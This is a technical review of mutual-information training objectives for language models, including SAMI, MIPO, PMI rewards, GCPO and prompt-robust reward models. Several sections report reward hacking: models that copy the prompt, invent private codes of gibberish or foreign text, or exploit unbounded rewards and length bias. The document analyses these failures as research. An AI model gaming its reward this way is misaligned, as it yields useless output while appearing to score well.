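Using more prompts brings the InfoNCE estimate closer to the true mutual information, but slowly. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) calculate that if the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. They conclude that nobody should use it to measure mutual information. Yet networks trained with their more accurate estimator did no better on later tasks. They think the benefit of such training comes from learning the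 ratio p(y|x)/p(y), which InfoNCE learns, up to a constant factor, however far its estimate falls below the true value.

### SAMI: making responses depend on written principles

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) uses InfoNCE to teach models to follow a constitution, a short list of principles placed in the prompt. The method, SAMI, keeps the user's query fixed and varies the constitution, so it raises the conditional mutual information between constitution and response given the query. One round of training has four steps.

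1. A language model writes principles and their opposites, and different combinations of these make different constitutions.
2. For each query, the model in training answers under two of the constitutions.
3. It computes the log-probability of both answers under both constitutions, which gives a grid of two rows and two columns.
4. The training step raises each answer's probability under its own constitution relative to the other entries in the same row and the same column.

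There are three rounds. Each starts again from the original model but uses answers from the most recently trained one.

Comparing along a row of the three-prompt grid tests which prompt produced a given response, and "I don't know" scores only 40%. Comparing down a column tests which response belongs to a given prompt. In the third column "I don't know" scores 99.8%, because the other two replies hardly ever follow "Where do you live?" The column comparison would need to divide each probability by p(y) to be a true bound. Fränken and colleagues omit this division by assuming that all the sampled responses are equally common overall, but generic responses violate that assumption. They kept both directions because the combination gave a more stable estimate.

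Fränken and colleagues generate SAMI's answers with greedy decoding, so each constitution produces one fixed answer. A perfect guesser could then be certain which constitution produced an answer, and training pushes the shares toward 100%. If the answers were instead drawn at random from the model about to be trained, the row comparison would at first teach it nothing on average. The model's own probabilities would already be the best possible guide to which constitution produced an answer, and InfoNCE is lowest when that is true.

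In the main test, Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a base model with no training in following instructions, on principles of helpfulness and harmlessness written by Claude Opus. GPT-4 then judged which of two responses fitted the constitution better, on 250 helpfulness queries and 250 harmlessness queries. Such judges favour long answers, and SAMI had made the answers longer, so they averaged two win rates, one for queries where the trained model's answer was longer and one for the rest. After three rounds, the trained model won 66% of comparisons with the base model on helpfulness queries and 77% on harmlessness queries.

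The SAMI-trained model won 54% and 57% of comparisons against Mistral AI's own instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B. Fränken and colleagues' conclusion that SAMI aligns models better than instruction training does is too strong. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, and the judge scored adherence to the sort of principles that only the SAMI model had been trained on.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the trained Mistral 7B beat the base model in 70% or 71% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the principles, but lost narrowly to the instruction-trained version. The base model was sometimes very easy to beat. In one example, it repeated the same sentence about a jealous girlfriend until it reached the length limit.

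The best evidence that SAMI teaches something general comes from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Fränken and colleagues trained it on 15 principles and held back five more for testing. The principles included talking like a pirate and using emojis. When allowed to reason before summarising, the trained model beat its base version in 68% of comparisons on the training principles and 67% on the held-out ones.

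Some of the examples show that a response can depend on a constitution just by quoting it. Given a constitution that calls for "detailed and insightful" answers, the trained model introduces its pumpkin pie recipe as "a detailed and insightful recipe", but the recipe is no more detailed than the base model's. Asked for pranks with a pen, the trained model opens by citing "the constitution", which the user has presumably never seen, and then offers five harmless ideas, the first and last of which are identical. This is still less evasive than the base model's response, which was an outright refusal.

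Training for too long produces gibberish. The loss makes this possible because it depends only on ratios within the grid. If every response in the grid became a million times less likely, the loss would stay the same, and the lost probability could go to any text. Fränken and colleagues prevent this by stopping early, training Mistral 7B for only two, four and six steps in its three rounds, with 128 queries in each step. They also tried the usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, but it didn't help in early tests.

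### MIPO: rejecting answers to the wrong prompt

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to create a similar contrast. DPO normally learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. In the paper's method, MIPO, the model writes the chosen response to the right prompt and the rejected response to either a random prompt or a version of the right prompt with some information missing. Standard DPO then trains on the pair as if both responses were answers to the right prompt.

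DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model p. It gives each response the score

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / p(y|x) ],

where β sets how strongly a given score changes the model. It treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that the higher-scoring response is the chosen one, and adjusts π to make those predictions as accurate as possible.

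The true odds are easy to work out for MIPO's pairs. The chosen response comes from p(y|x). The rejected one comes from a random prompt, so over many pairs it follows p(y), the average over prompts. For two responses a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are therefore

p(a|x) p(b) / [ p(b|x) p(a) ],

and their logarithm is PMI(x, a) − PMI(x, b). DPO predicts best when r(x, y) equals PMI(x, y), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. So the reward it learns is PMI under the reference model.

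Suppose a pair for the prompt "How old are you?" consists of "Twenty-five" and "I don't know". With the probabilities from the first section, the odds that "Twenty-five" is the chosen response are 0.04 × 0.08 to 0.10 × 0.0004, or 80 to 1. "I don't know" appears among the rejected responses almost as often as among the chosen ones, so its reward is only 0.22.

This is InfoNCE with one prompt and two candidate responses. The bound on mutual information can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the reward for a single response has no such limit, and "Twenty-five" gets 4.61.

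*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also describes DPO in terms of mutual information, but between a response and its label, "chosen" or "rejected", with the prompt held fixed. The method learns from ordinary preference data and never compares prompts, so a generic response that people like would earn a high reward.

### The link with guidance

The two expressions for r have a further consequence. Setting β log [π(y|x)/p(y|x)] equal to the PMI plus a constant, and solving for π, gives

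π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(1+1/β) / p(y)^(1/β).

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance over whole responses, with a guidance strength of γ = 1 + 1/β. A model trained perfectly with MIPO would write, without guidance, what the original model would write under ideal guidance. It would also avoid the error in the per-token rule, which undervalues ordinary opening words that lead to specific answers. However, training fixes the guidance strength, which users could otherwise change from one request to the next.

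Nam and colleagues set β to 0.1, which corresponds to γ = 11. That is much stronger than any guidance setting that worked well, and a model that reached it would be useless. It would make the garbled "Twenty old five am" from the earlier example 250,000 times as likely as "Twenty-five".

The trained models evidently stay far from this ideal. Nam and colleagues use a very low learning rate and usually go through the data once. The gradient also shrinks as the model learns to tell the pairs apart. A reply with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear in the training pairs, so training rarely reinforces it directly. The formula describes the direction of training, and stopping early, as in SAMI, is part of why the method works.

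Image generation researchers had already tried to train guidance into a model. *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment* (2024) describes fine-tuning on images paired with their correct labels and with labels shuffled within a batch. For diffusion models, *MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that guidance gives the exact solution to a weighted contrastive training objective. The paper's own contrastive training narrows the gap between unguided and guided images but doesn't close it.

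### Results on personalisation

Nam and colleagues mainly tested whether MIPO helps a model adapt its answers to a user. The prompt contains a question and a description of the user's preferences, such as a liking for vivid detail. The chosen response answers the question using those preferences, while the rejected response answers it using another user's preferences or none. The reward is therefore conditional PMI, the same difference that *Context Steering* amplifies during decoding.

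The experiments used five models that already followed instructions, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, and three sets of questions. Two of the sets, Community Alignment and PRISM, come from real users, and a model wins when a judge rates its answer at least as highly as the one the user had picked. On the third, Multifaceted Bench, the judge compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4o, which is also given the preferences. The judges were larger models from the same families. The table gives each model's win rates in percent before and after MIPO, with the preferences in the prompt both times.

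| Model | Community Alignment, before | After | PRISM, before | After | Multifaceted Bench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 78.0 | 93.7 | 72.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3B | 78.0 | 90.3 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 94.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 63.5 | 78.8 | 39.2 | 60.3 | 39.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 76.0 | 80.3 | 49.5 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

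The gains are large for the small models. Nam and colleagues' headline figure is a 51% relative improvement for Qwen 1.5B, whose average win rate rose 24 points, from 47% to 71%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.5 and 3.6 points from a single training run. With 84 to 200 test questions per set, each figure has a standard error of three to five points, so these gains could be noise. Putting the preferences in the prompt had helped this model far more, raising its average from 36% to 69%.

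The table also slightly favours MIPO, because Nam and colleagues tried several kinds of rejected response and report the best result for each model and test. Their adaptation of SAMI to the same task still did nearly as well, matching or beating MIPO in seven of the 15 combinations of model and test. This suggests that the contrast between contexts matters more than the particular loss. Online reinforcement learning with mutual information as the only reward did worse than MIPO in all 15 combinations, but a version that added a judge's score to the reward beat MIPO on all three tests for Qwen 7B.

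They also trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on Multifaceted Bench. Four other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared its answers with those of the untrained version, which was given the same preferences. The trained model won 54% to 62% of the comparisons, depending on the judge and the kind of rejected response. Although all four judges favored it, they judged the same answers to the same small set of questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. On this evidence, MIPO probably helps large models slightly.

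Answers to different users also became less alike. Nam and colleagues measured overlap with self-BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a model's outputs have in common. Average overlap fell for all five models, from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen 1.5B but only from 0.310 to 0.309 for Qwen 7B. But for Llama 3B, overlap rose on both sets of real users' questions and fell only on Multifaceted Bench.

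Nam and colleagues call this an increase in diversity, but in the terms used earlier it is closer to specificity, because the outputs they compare answer different prompts. A large γ sharpens the distribution in the formula for the ideal model, so repeated answers to one prompt should become more alike. Nam and colleagues find something like this in multiple-choice tests, where the trained models spread their probability over fewer options when they answered correctly.

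### Which rejected responses work

Contrasting chosen responses with rejected ones contributes to the improvement, beyond the effect of further training on the model's own responses. One version of MIPO creates no new responses and instead reshuffles the chosen ones, so that a response to one prompt becomes the rejected response to another. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses uses the same text, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the contrast. On the four smaller models, reshuffled MIPO beat fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons, by 0.8 to 15.8 points. Fine-tuning alone helped the Llama models in most tests but often lowered the scores of the Qwen models.

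For personalisation, however, reshuffling was usually the weakest choice. The table shows average win rates in percent across the three tests.

| Model | Before training | Reshuffled responses | Another user's preferences | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 76.6 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3B | 79.4 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 47.3 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 62.9 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 71.4 |

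A reshuffled response usually answers a different question, so the model can identify it as the rejected one from its subject alone, without using the user's preferences. Once the model does this reliably, it has little left to learn from such pairs. A response to the same question without the preferences differs from the preferred response only in whether it reflects them. The "neutral version" baseline has the same advantage over random prompts.

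A more extreme control used random strings of letters and digits as the rejected responses. Llama 1B stayed at 79.8% on Multifaceted Bench, compared with 89.7% when the rejected responses followed another user's preferences. Qwen 1.5B fell to 34.5% from a higher score before training, compared with 56.0% when the rejected responses followed another user's preferences. For three of the four models tested, training against random strings gave almost exactly the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, which is plausible because learning to avoid nonsense teaches a model nothing about its prompt.

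Nam and colleagues also varied the number of rejected responses for each chosen one. Going from one to ten raised Llama 1B from 89.7% to 94.1% and Qwen 3B from 70.6% to 78.6%, but lowered Llama 3B from 94.8% to 92.2%. They take the general rise as evidence that more rejected responses tighten the bound on mutual information. With 84 test questions, most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

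### Mathematics and multiple-choice questions

MIPO can also use the whole prompt when there is no separate user description. Nam and colleagues tried this on two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and on the easy and hard parts of ARC, which has multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The rejected response was the model's answer to a different question. The table gives the average percent accuracy across the four tests.

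| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on its own responses | MIPO on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 37.7 | 35.5 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3B | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and test, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Llama 1B improved by 6 to 8 points on each of the four tests. Llama 3B gained 4.9 points on the easy science questions but fell slightly on both sets of arithmetic problems. Qwen 7B gained 2.2 points on the hard science questions and almost nothing on the other tests. Nam and colleagues suspect that Qwen 7B had already been trained so much on problems like those in GSM8K that it had little room to improve.

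It is odd that this works, since MIPO uses no information about which answers are correct. A chosen response may contain a wrong solution, and the rejected one may be a perfect solution to another problem. Training can teach the model to use the numbers and options in its prompt, which would help a small model that often loses track of the question, but it can't teach the model to avoid an arithmetic slip that uses all the right numbers. The weakest model gained most, which fits this explanation, but Nam and colleagues don't break the errors down by kind, so it remains a guess.

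### How far the judges can be trusted

The personalisation results depend on the judges, which Nam and colleagues name as a limitation. They report that their judges agreed with real users' choices 92% to 93.5% of the time, counting ties as agreement. If ties count as errors, the Llama judge agreed with users 76% of the time on Community Alignment and 68.5% on PRISM, and the Qwen judge 63% on Community Alignment and 78% on PRISM. Counting ties as agreement can make the measure nearly meaningless. A smaller Qwen model that gave almost everything top marks scored 100% that way, but 6% when ties counted as errors. Ties also count as wins in the main results, so a 94% win rate doesn't mean the judge preferred the model's answer 94% of the time.

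The judge's instructions are a bigger problem. Under them, the judge gives a response a score of 1 if it is general and 5 if it addresses the user's preference. Like the human judgments in the 2015 experiments, these scores measure whether the method made responses more specific, which is what it trains for. A user might find the more general answer more useful.

In one published example, a user says they like answers that are considerate about dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health, then asks why a character in a dialogue agrees to come to lunch. The character has just said they are longing for a salad. Before training, Llama 3B misunderstood the question. After training, it gave four reasons, the first three under the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters". It suggested that the character might have a cultural preference for salads, though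 nothing in the dialogue supports this. The new answer is better, but it turns the user's wishes about tone into claims about the character. If the user had also described their opinions, the same training would have made the answer depend more on those too.

Real users in the two datasets had picked the responses they liked without saying why, so GPT-4o inferred their preferences from those choices and wrote the descriptions as instructions. Every method received the same descriptions, which is fair to them all. But the comparison then tests how well they follow clear written preferences, which users rarely supply in practice. Nam and colleagues note that even the best reward models correctly predict people's choices only 60% to 62% of the time from what users say about themselves or from their past conversations.

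MIPO also depends on how varied the training prompts are. If two prompts are nearly the same, the chosen and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution, so their expected PMI is close to zero and the label is nearly random.

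## What happens when mutual information itself is the reward

SAMI and MIPO learn from responses that a model wrote before each round of training. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses during training, and each update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Using PMI as the reward is the most direct way to train for specificity, but it also reinforces any text that scores well, including text nobody would want to read.

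### Fixed and live scoring

The probabilities in the reward can come from a frozen copy of the original model, p, or from the model in training, π. The two versions are

fixed scoring: log p(y|x) − log p(y)

live scoring: log π(y|x) − log π(y).

A fixed scorer gives the same response the same reward throughout training. With live scoring, the average reward is the trained model's own mutual information, and each update changes the reward a given response receives.

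Suppose half of all prompts ask for an age and half ask for a name. The original model opens 51% of its answers about age with "Sure" and 49% with "Certainly", and it does the reverse for names. After a question about age, the PMI of "Sure" is log(0.51/0.50), or about 0.02. Under live scoring, an update makes "Sure" a little more common after questions about age and a little rarer after questions about names. This raises the PMI of "Sure" after questions about age, so the next update is stronger. The process can continue until each opening appears after only one kind of question and has a PMI of log 2, or about 0.69. A fixed scorer would still give "Sure" 0.02.

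Early dialogue researchers kept the scoring models fixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) describes rewarding each finished reply with a mutual-information score from forward and backward models trained beforehand. *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation* (2020) reports that when the backward model was trained alongside the one that writes replies, it became better at recovering prompts from generated replies than from human ones. As a result, replies that looked more human received lower rewards. An adversarial training scheme reversed this effect.

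### Copying and private codes

The mutual information between prompts X and responses Y equals H(X) − H(X|Y), so it can't exceed H(X), the entropy of the prompts. It reaches that limit whenever every response identifies its prompt. Repeating the prompt does this, and so does any private code that gives each prompt its own label.

A set of 64 equally common questions could consist of 32 pairs, where both questions in a pair have the same answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?"

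| What the model writes | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| The same stock reply to every question | 0 |
| The correct answer and nothing else | 3.47 |
| The question, word for word | 4.16 |
| A number from 1 to 64 that identifies the question | 4.16 |
| The correct answer followed by the question | 4.16 |

Correct answers score lower than copies because "Paris" could answer two of the questions. The last row shows that a good response can also reach the maximum, but it scores no higher than a bare copy. Long, detailed answers usually identify their question, so they score close to the limit whether or not they are accurate.

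A private code can look like ordinary text, since it could be a choice of synonyms, a style of punctuation or a foreign language. If the reward measures how much the response depends on a user's profile, given the question, the response only has to reveal the profile to score well, for example by opening with "Since you enjoy vivid detail".

### Copying in DialoGPT

Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained DialoGPT with the probability of the prompt given the response as the reward. The reward on held-out conversations improved steadily, but training easily ended in what they call a "parroting model", which "simply repeats the source sentence". They describe this as a locally optimal solution, but it is probably close to the best possible one for this reward, since no response identifies a prompt better than a copy of it.

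Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They suggest that transformers are more prone to it than recurrent networks, an older design that had not collapsed in the same way, because transformers are more powerful. The scorer appears to have been the pre-trained backward model the team used for reranking. If so, freezing the scorer did not prevent copying, as expected, since a backward model needs no special training to predict a prompt from a copy of it.

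### Gibberish and foreign languages

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of private codes. The researchers put a strategy number from 1 to 5 before each arithmetic word problem and rewarded the model when its response depended on the number. They wanted five different approaches to the same problem, so that at least one would succeed. They used live scoring, and most of their runs also rewarded correct answers.

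Training often collapsed because the model wrote a different kind of gibberish for each strategy number. One Qwen model answered in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax for some of the numbers. These answers are easy to tell apart, but they don't necessarily solve the problem in different ways. In a Llama model, responses for strategy 1 were often chaotic and self-referential. They were correct 54.6% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for the other four strategies.

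Their formula also rewards the same clue repeatedly. At each token, it compares the chosen strategy's prediction with an unweighted average of all five strategies' predictions, even if earlier words have already revealed the strategy. An exact calculation would add almost nothing for the second Spanish word, but their formula keeps increasing the reward. Shah and colleagues report an average score of 8.05 for one Qwen run, although mutual information with five equally likely strategies can't exceed log 5, or about 1.61.

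### MIPO against live rewards

Nam and colleagues compared MIPO, whose implicit reward is PMI under the frozen original model, with two methods that use live scoring. Those two methods both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One rewards only the conditional PMI between the response and the user's preferences. The other adds this PMI to a score from a judge, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The table gives average win rates in percent across the three personalisation tests, with the preferences always in the prompt.

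| Model | Before training | Live PMI only | Judge only | Judge and live PMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 76.6 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3B | 79.4 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 47.3 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 62.9 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.0 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 71.4 |

Training on live PMI alone left three of the five models slightly or much worse than before. Adding the judge helped, but the combination still did worse than MIPO in 12 of the 15 pairings of model and test. Some of the figures may be wrong, because Llama 3B and Qwen 3B have identical results on Community Alignment for both live methods, down to the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

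Qwen 7B is the exception. With the judge and live PMI together, it scored 86.0% on Community Alignment, compared with 81.5% for MIPO, 64.4% on PRISM, compared with 58.8%, and 78.6% on Multifaceted Bench, compared with 73.8%. These results come from single runs, while the smaller models had three each. Much of the advantage also came from the judge, which beat MIPO on two of the three tests without PMI.

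The judge was probably more useful here because it was a better model. Nam and colleagues checked how often each judge gave real users' preferred responses a higher score. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen did so 63.5% of the time on Community Alignment and 72.5% on PRISM, compared with 27.5% and 42.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The judge's instructions during training were also almost the same as in the final test, which favours any method trained on its scores.

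Nam and colleagues attribute the poor results of live scoring to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the responses. Their reward makes this easier because it subtracts the live model's prediction made without the user's preferences, rather than its prediction averaged over users. This removes the upper limit that mutual information has, so the model can raise its reward indefinitely by making its prediction without preferences worse, even if its personalised answers stay the same.

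But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of live scoring. MIPO trains on fixed pairs of responses, while PPO trains on new ones, and no PPO run used a frozen PMI reward. SAMI also uses the live model's probabilities, yet it did nearly as well as MIPO. Its training responses are written in advance, so the model can't invent a code during a round and immediately earn a reward for it. Training on fixed responses may therefore matter as much as freezing the scorer.

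### Penalties for leaving the original model

Freezing the scorer protects against codes that the original model can't decode, but not against copying the prompt. Developers can also subtract a penalty of β log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)], which grows as the trained model π makes a response more likely than it was under the original model p. For a fixed reward r, the model that maximises the average reward minus this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to p(y|x) e^(r/β).

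Suppose a prompt appears once in every million prompts. The original model gives a particular good answer to it 1% of the time, and gives the same answer just as often to 99 other equally common prompts. That answer's PMI is log 10,000, or 9.2. The original model copies the prompt only once in a million times, but the copy's PMI is log 1,000,000, or 13.8. At β = 1, the ideal trained model gives the good answer a hundred times as often as the copy. At β = 0.5 the two are equally likely, and at β = 0.1 the copy is 10¹⁶ times as likely. A penalty can prevent copying, but it has to be strong, and the reward for copying is larger for rarer prompts.

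In their PPO runs, Nam and colleagues started the penalty's weight at a very low 0.001. Zhang, Sun and colleagues left training with such restraints to future work.

Shah and colleagues tested a penalty in runs with no reward for correct answers. The table gives the percentage of 500 problems that each model solved at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Before training | Mutual information only | With a penalty |
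|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 70.4 | 62.0 | 71.2 |

The first two models improved without the penalty only because Shah and colleagues used versions saved before training collapsed. The penalty apparently kept the smallest model from failing, but the runs with a penalty also used learning rates 20 to 33 times lower, which could account for some or all of the added stability.

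### A second reward for quality

On the same measure, two of these models scored higher with both the mutual information reward and a reward for correct answers than with the correctness reward alone. Qwen rose from 89.8% to 93.0% and Llama from 93.2% to 94.0%, though the Llama difference could easily be due to chance. The small R1-distilled model fell from 75.6% to 60.6%.

Adding a second reward doesn't reliably prevent collapse, because a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on the other. Shah and colleagues list training accuracy for 12 runs that combined rewards, and four of them ended below 20%. In one Llama run, the mutual-information score averaged 6.35 while accuracy was 1.0%. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, a model can earn far more by writing a recognisable code than by answering correctly.

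Another experiment capped the mutual-information reward at 1.0 in a toy arithmetic task with a very small network. The share of problems solved within five attempts rose from 79.3% to 89.7%, but the success rate of a single attempt fell from 79.3% to 39.0%. This may be worthwhile when a program can check all five answers, but not when someone asks a chatbot once.

Live scoring has worked better for questions about images. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, combined a correctness reward with a term that encourages the model to depend on the image. The term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or average log-ratio, between the live model's predictions with the full image and its predictions with part of the image hidden (60%, for example). Average accuracy on visual reasoning tests rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter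 model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Wang, Guo and colleagues warn that this term has no upper limit and that a model may "hack" it until performance collapses. They noticed that the entropy of both predictions rises during a collapse, so they added a penalty on both. With another training algorithm, DAPO, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55.0% to 63.2%, partly because the model trained without their additions collapsed late in training.

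None of these researchers tested a penalty for copying. The simplest version would subtract points for words shared with the prompt. It would catch a verbatim copy, but not a paraphrase or a number code, and it would penalise answers that need the user's own words, such as a corrected paragraph. Another option is to subtract the scores of a weaker model that also copies, which reduced copying in O'Brien and Lewis's decoding experiments.

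### Using the contrast only to assign credit

Guidance Contrastive Policy Optimization (GCPO), a 2026 method by Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, uses the contrast between prompts only to set how much each token contributes to the update, not as a reward. Whether a response is reinforced depends on a separate check of its final answer.

GCPO builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including punctuation and filler.

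For each token, GCPO calculates the KL divergence between the model's predictions under the original prompt and under a contrasting one. It then ranks the tokens in the response by this divergence and converts the ranks into weights from 0 to 1. In a correct answer from the example, a token at the 90th percentile gets 0.9 × 1.73, or 1.56, and the lowest-ranked token gets 0. In a wrong answer, the 90th-percentile token gets −0.52.

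Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues tested this on two models that answer questions about images. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five tests. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, treats all tokens in a response equally. VPPO, an earlier method, counts only the 40% of tokens that depend most on the image.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | VPPO | GCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.5 | 52.7 | 54.7 | 55.1 |
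| Qwen3-VL 8B | 51.6 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 68.1 |

GCPO beat DAPO on all ten combinations of model and test, and beat VPPO on nine. The margins over VPPO are mostly small, and the VPPO figures come from its developers' own runs. In image generation, GCPO scored 0.89 on a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, compared with 0.85 for GRPO and 0.80 for the model before training.

The choice of contrasting prompt affects performance. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL on one set of visual mathematics problems, where it scored 42.5% before training.

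| Contrasting prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (DAPO, with equal weights) | 82.1 |
| An empty prompt | 76.9 |
| The question without the image | 81.4 |
| "Answer the question" | 82.3 |
| The original prompt plus an instruction to answer wrongly | 83.1 |

The empty prompt, which comes closest to PMI, did worse than using no contrast. The best contrast concerns correctness more than specificity. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) also ties the contrast to correctness. It scores a reasoning step by how much the step favours the known right answer over wrong ones.

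Even with the empty prompt, the model ended up far better than it started. A bad contrast can give credit to the wrong tokens, but it can't make a failed answer count as a success. If the model copies its prompt and gets the answer wrong, the copied tokens receive negative credit, however specific they are. Ranking also keeps the average weight near one half, so a model can't increase its overall credit by exaggerating the contrast.

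This protection depends on ranking the divergences. When Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues instead rescaled the raw values using their minimum and maximum, accuracy fell to 62.5% because a few extreme tokens received most of the weight. The first token of a response often has an unusually large divergence. GCPO also needs a reliable score for the whole response. This is easy to get for a mathematics problem with a known answer but much harder for a request for advice.

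## Reward models that must attend to the prompt

For open-ended requests, the score for a whole response usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The reward model gives each response a number r(x, y). The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two such numbers into a predicted probability:

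P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

Training makes these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The prompt is part of the input, but nothing in the procedure forces the reward model to use it.

### How a reward model can do without the prompt

Suppose people chose the longer response in 80% of the training pairs. A reward model that always scores the longer response 1.39 points higher, whatever the prompt, predicts an 80% chance that people chose it. This lowers the average loss to 0.50, from the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) gives the same 80% example, and in its training data the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. A reward model can use bold type, stock opening phrases and a warm tone in the same way.

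Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that the problem is more general. There are far more possible responses than training pairs, so a given pair of responses typically appears with only one prompt, and a reward model could in principle fit every choice from the responses alone. They tested a reward model with 8 billion parameters by keeping each pair of responses but replacing its prompt with a random one from the model's training data. The differences in score between the paired responses stayed centred on their original values, even though the responses no longer answered the prompt.

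Length is the best-known bias of this kind, but there are others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 13 known patterns of reward hacking and found severe failures on some of the patterns.

Results from mathematics are more mixed. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reward models trained on correct and incorrect solutions to pick one of several attempts at each problem. They then hid the question from the reward model or replaced it with another. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of problems.

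| Model solving the problems | No reward model | With the question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 1B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on internal consistency, not on whether they solve the problem. But in the second row, the wrong question eliminated the entire benefit, so this reward model did compare the solution with the question. Removing the question probably does little harm because a written-out solution repeats most of the question's numbers.

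### Using answers to other prompts as losers

Liu and colleagues changed the training data so that features such as length would no longer predict the winner. Their method, RRM (robust reward model), takes each prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and adds the four responses from two other randomly selected examples. These six responses make 15 pairs, including the original. Eight pairs contain only one response written for the prompt, and that response counts as the winner even if people rejected it in the original comparison. The remaining six contain only responses to other prompts and are labeled as ties.

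In the eight mismatched pairs, the longer response wins half the time on average, because chosen and rejected responses appear equally often on each side. If it wins 80% of the original pairs, it wins only about 53% of all nine pairs that have a winner. The ties discourage any preference based on length alone.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that this removes the influence of such features entirely, but their conclusion is too strong. A reward model could rank relevant responses above irrelevant ones, prefer the longer of two relevant responses, and be indifferent between irrelevant ones. It would fit every added example perfectly and still be biased toward length. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks learn this rule in practice.

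They trained their reward models from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 700,000 preference pairs. To leave out the easiest additions, they first trained an ordinary reward model, scored half of the new pairs with it, and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. They kept about a third, many of which were presumably ties, where predicting any clear preference is an error.

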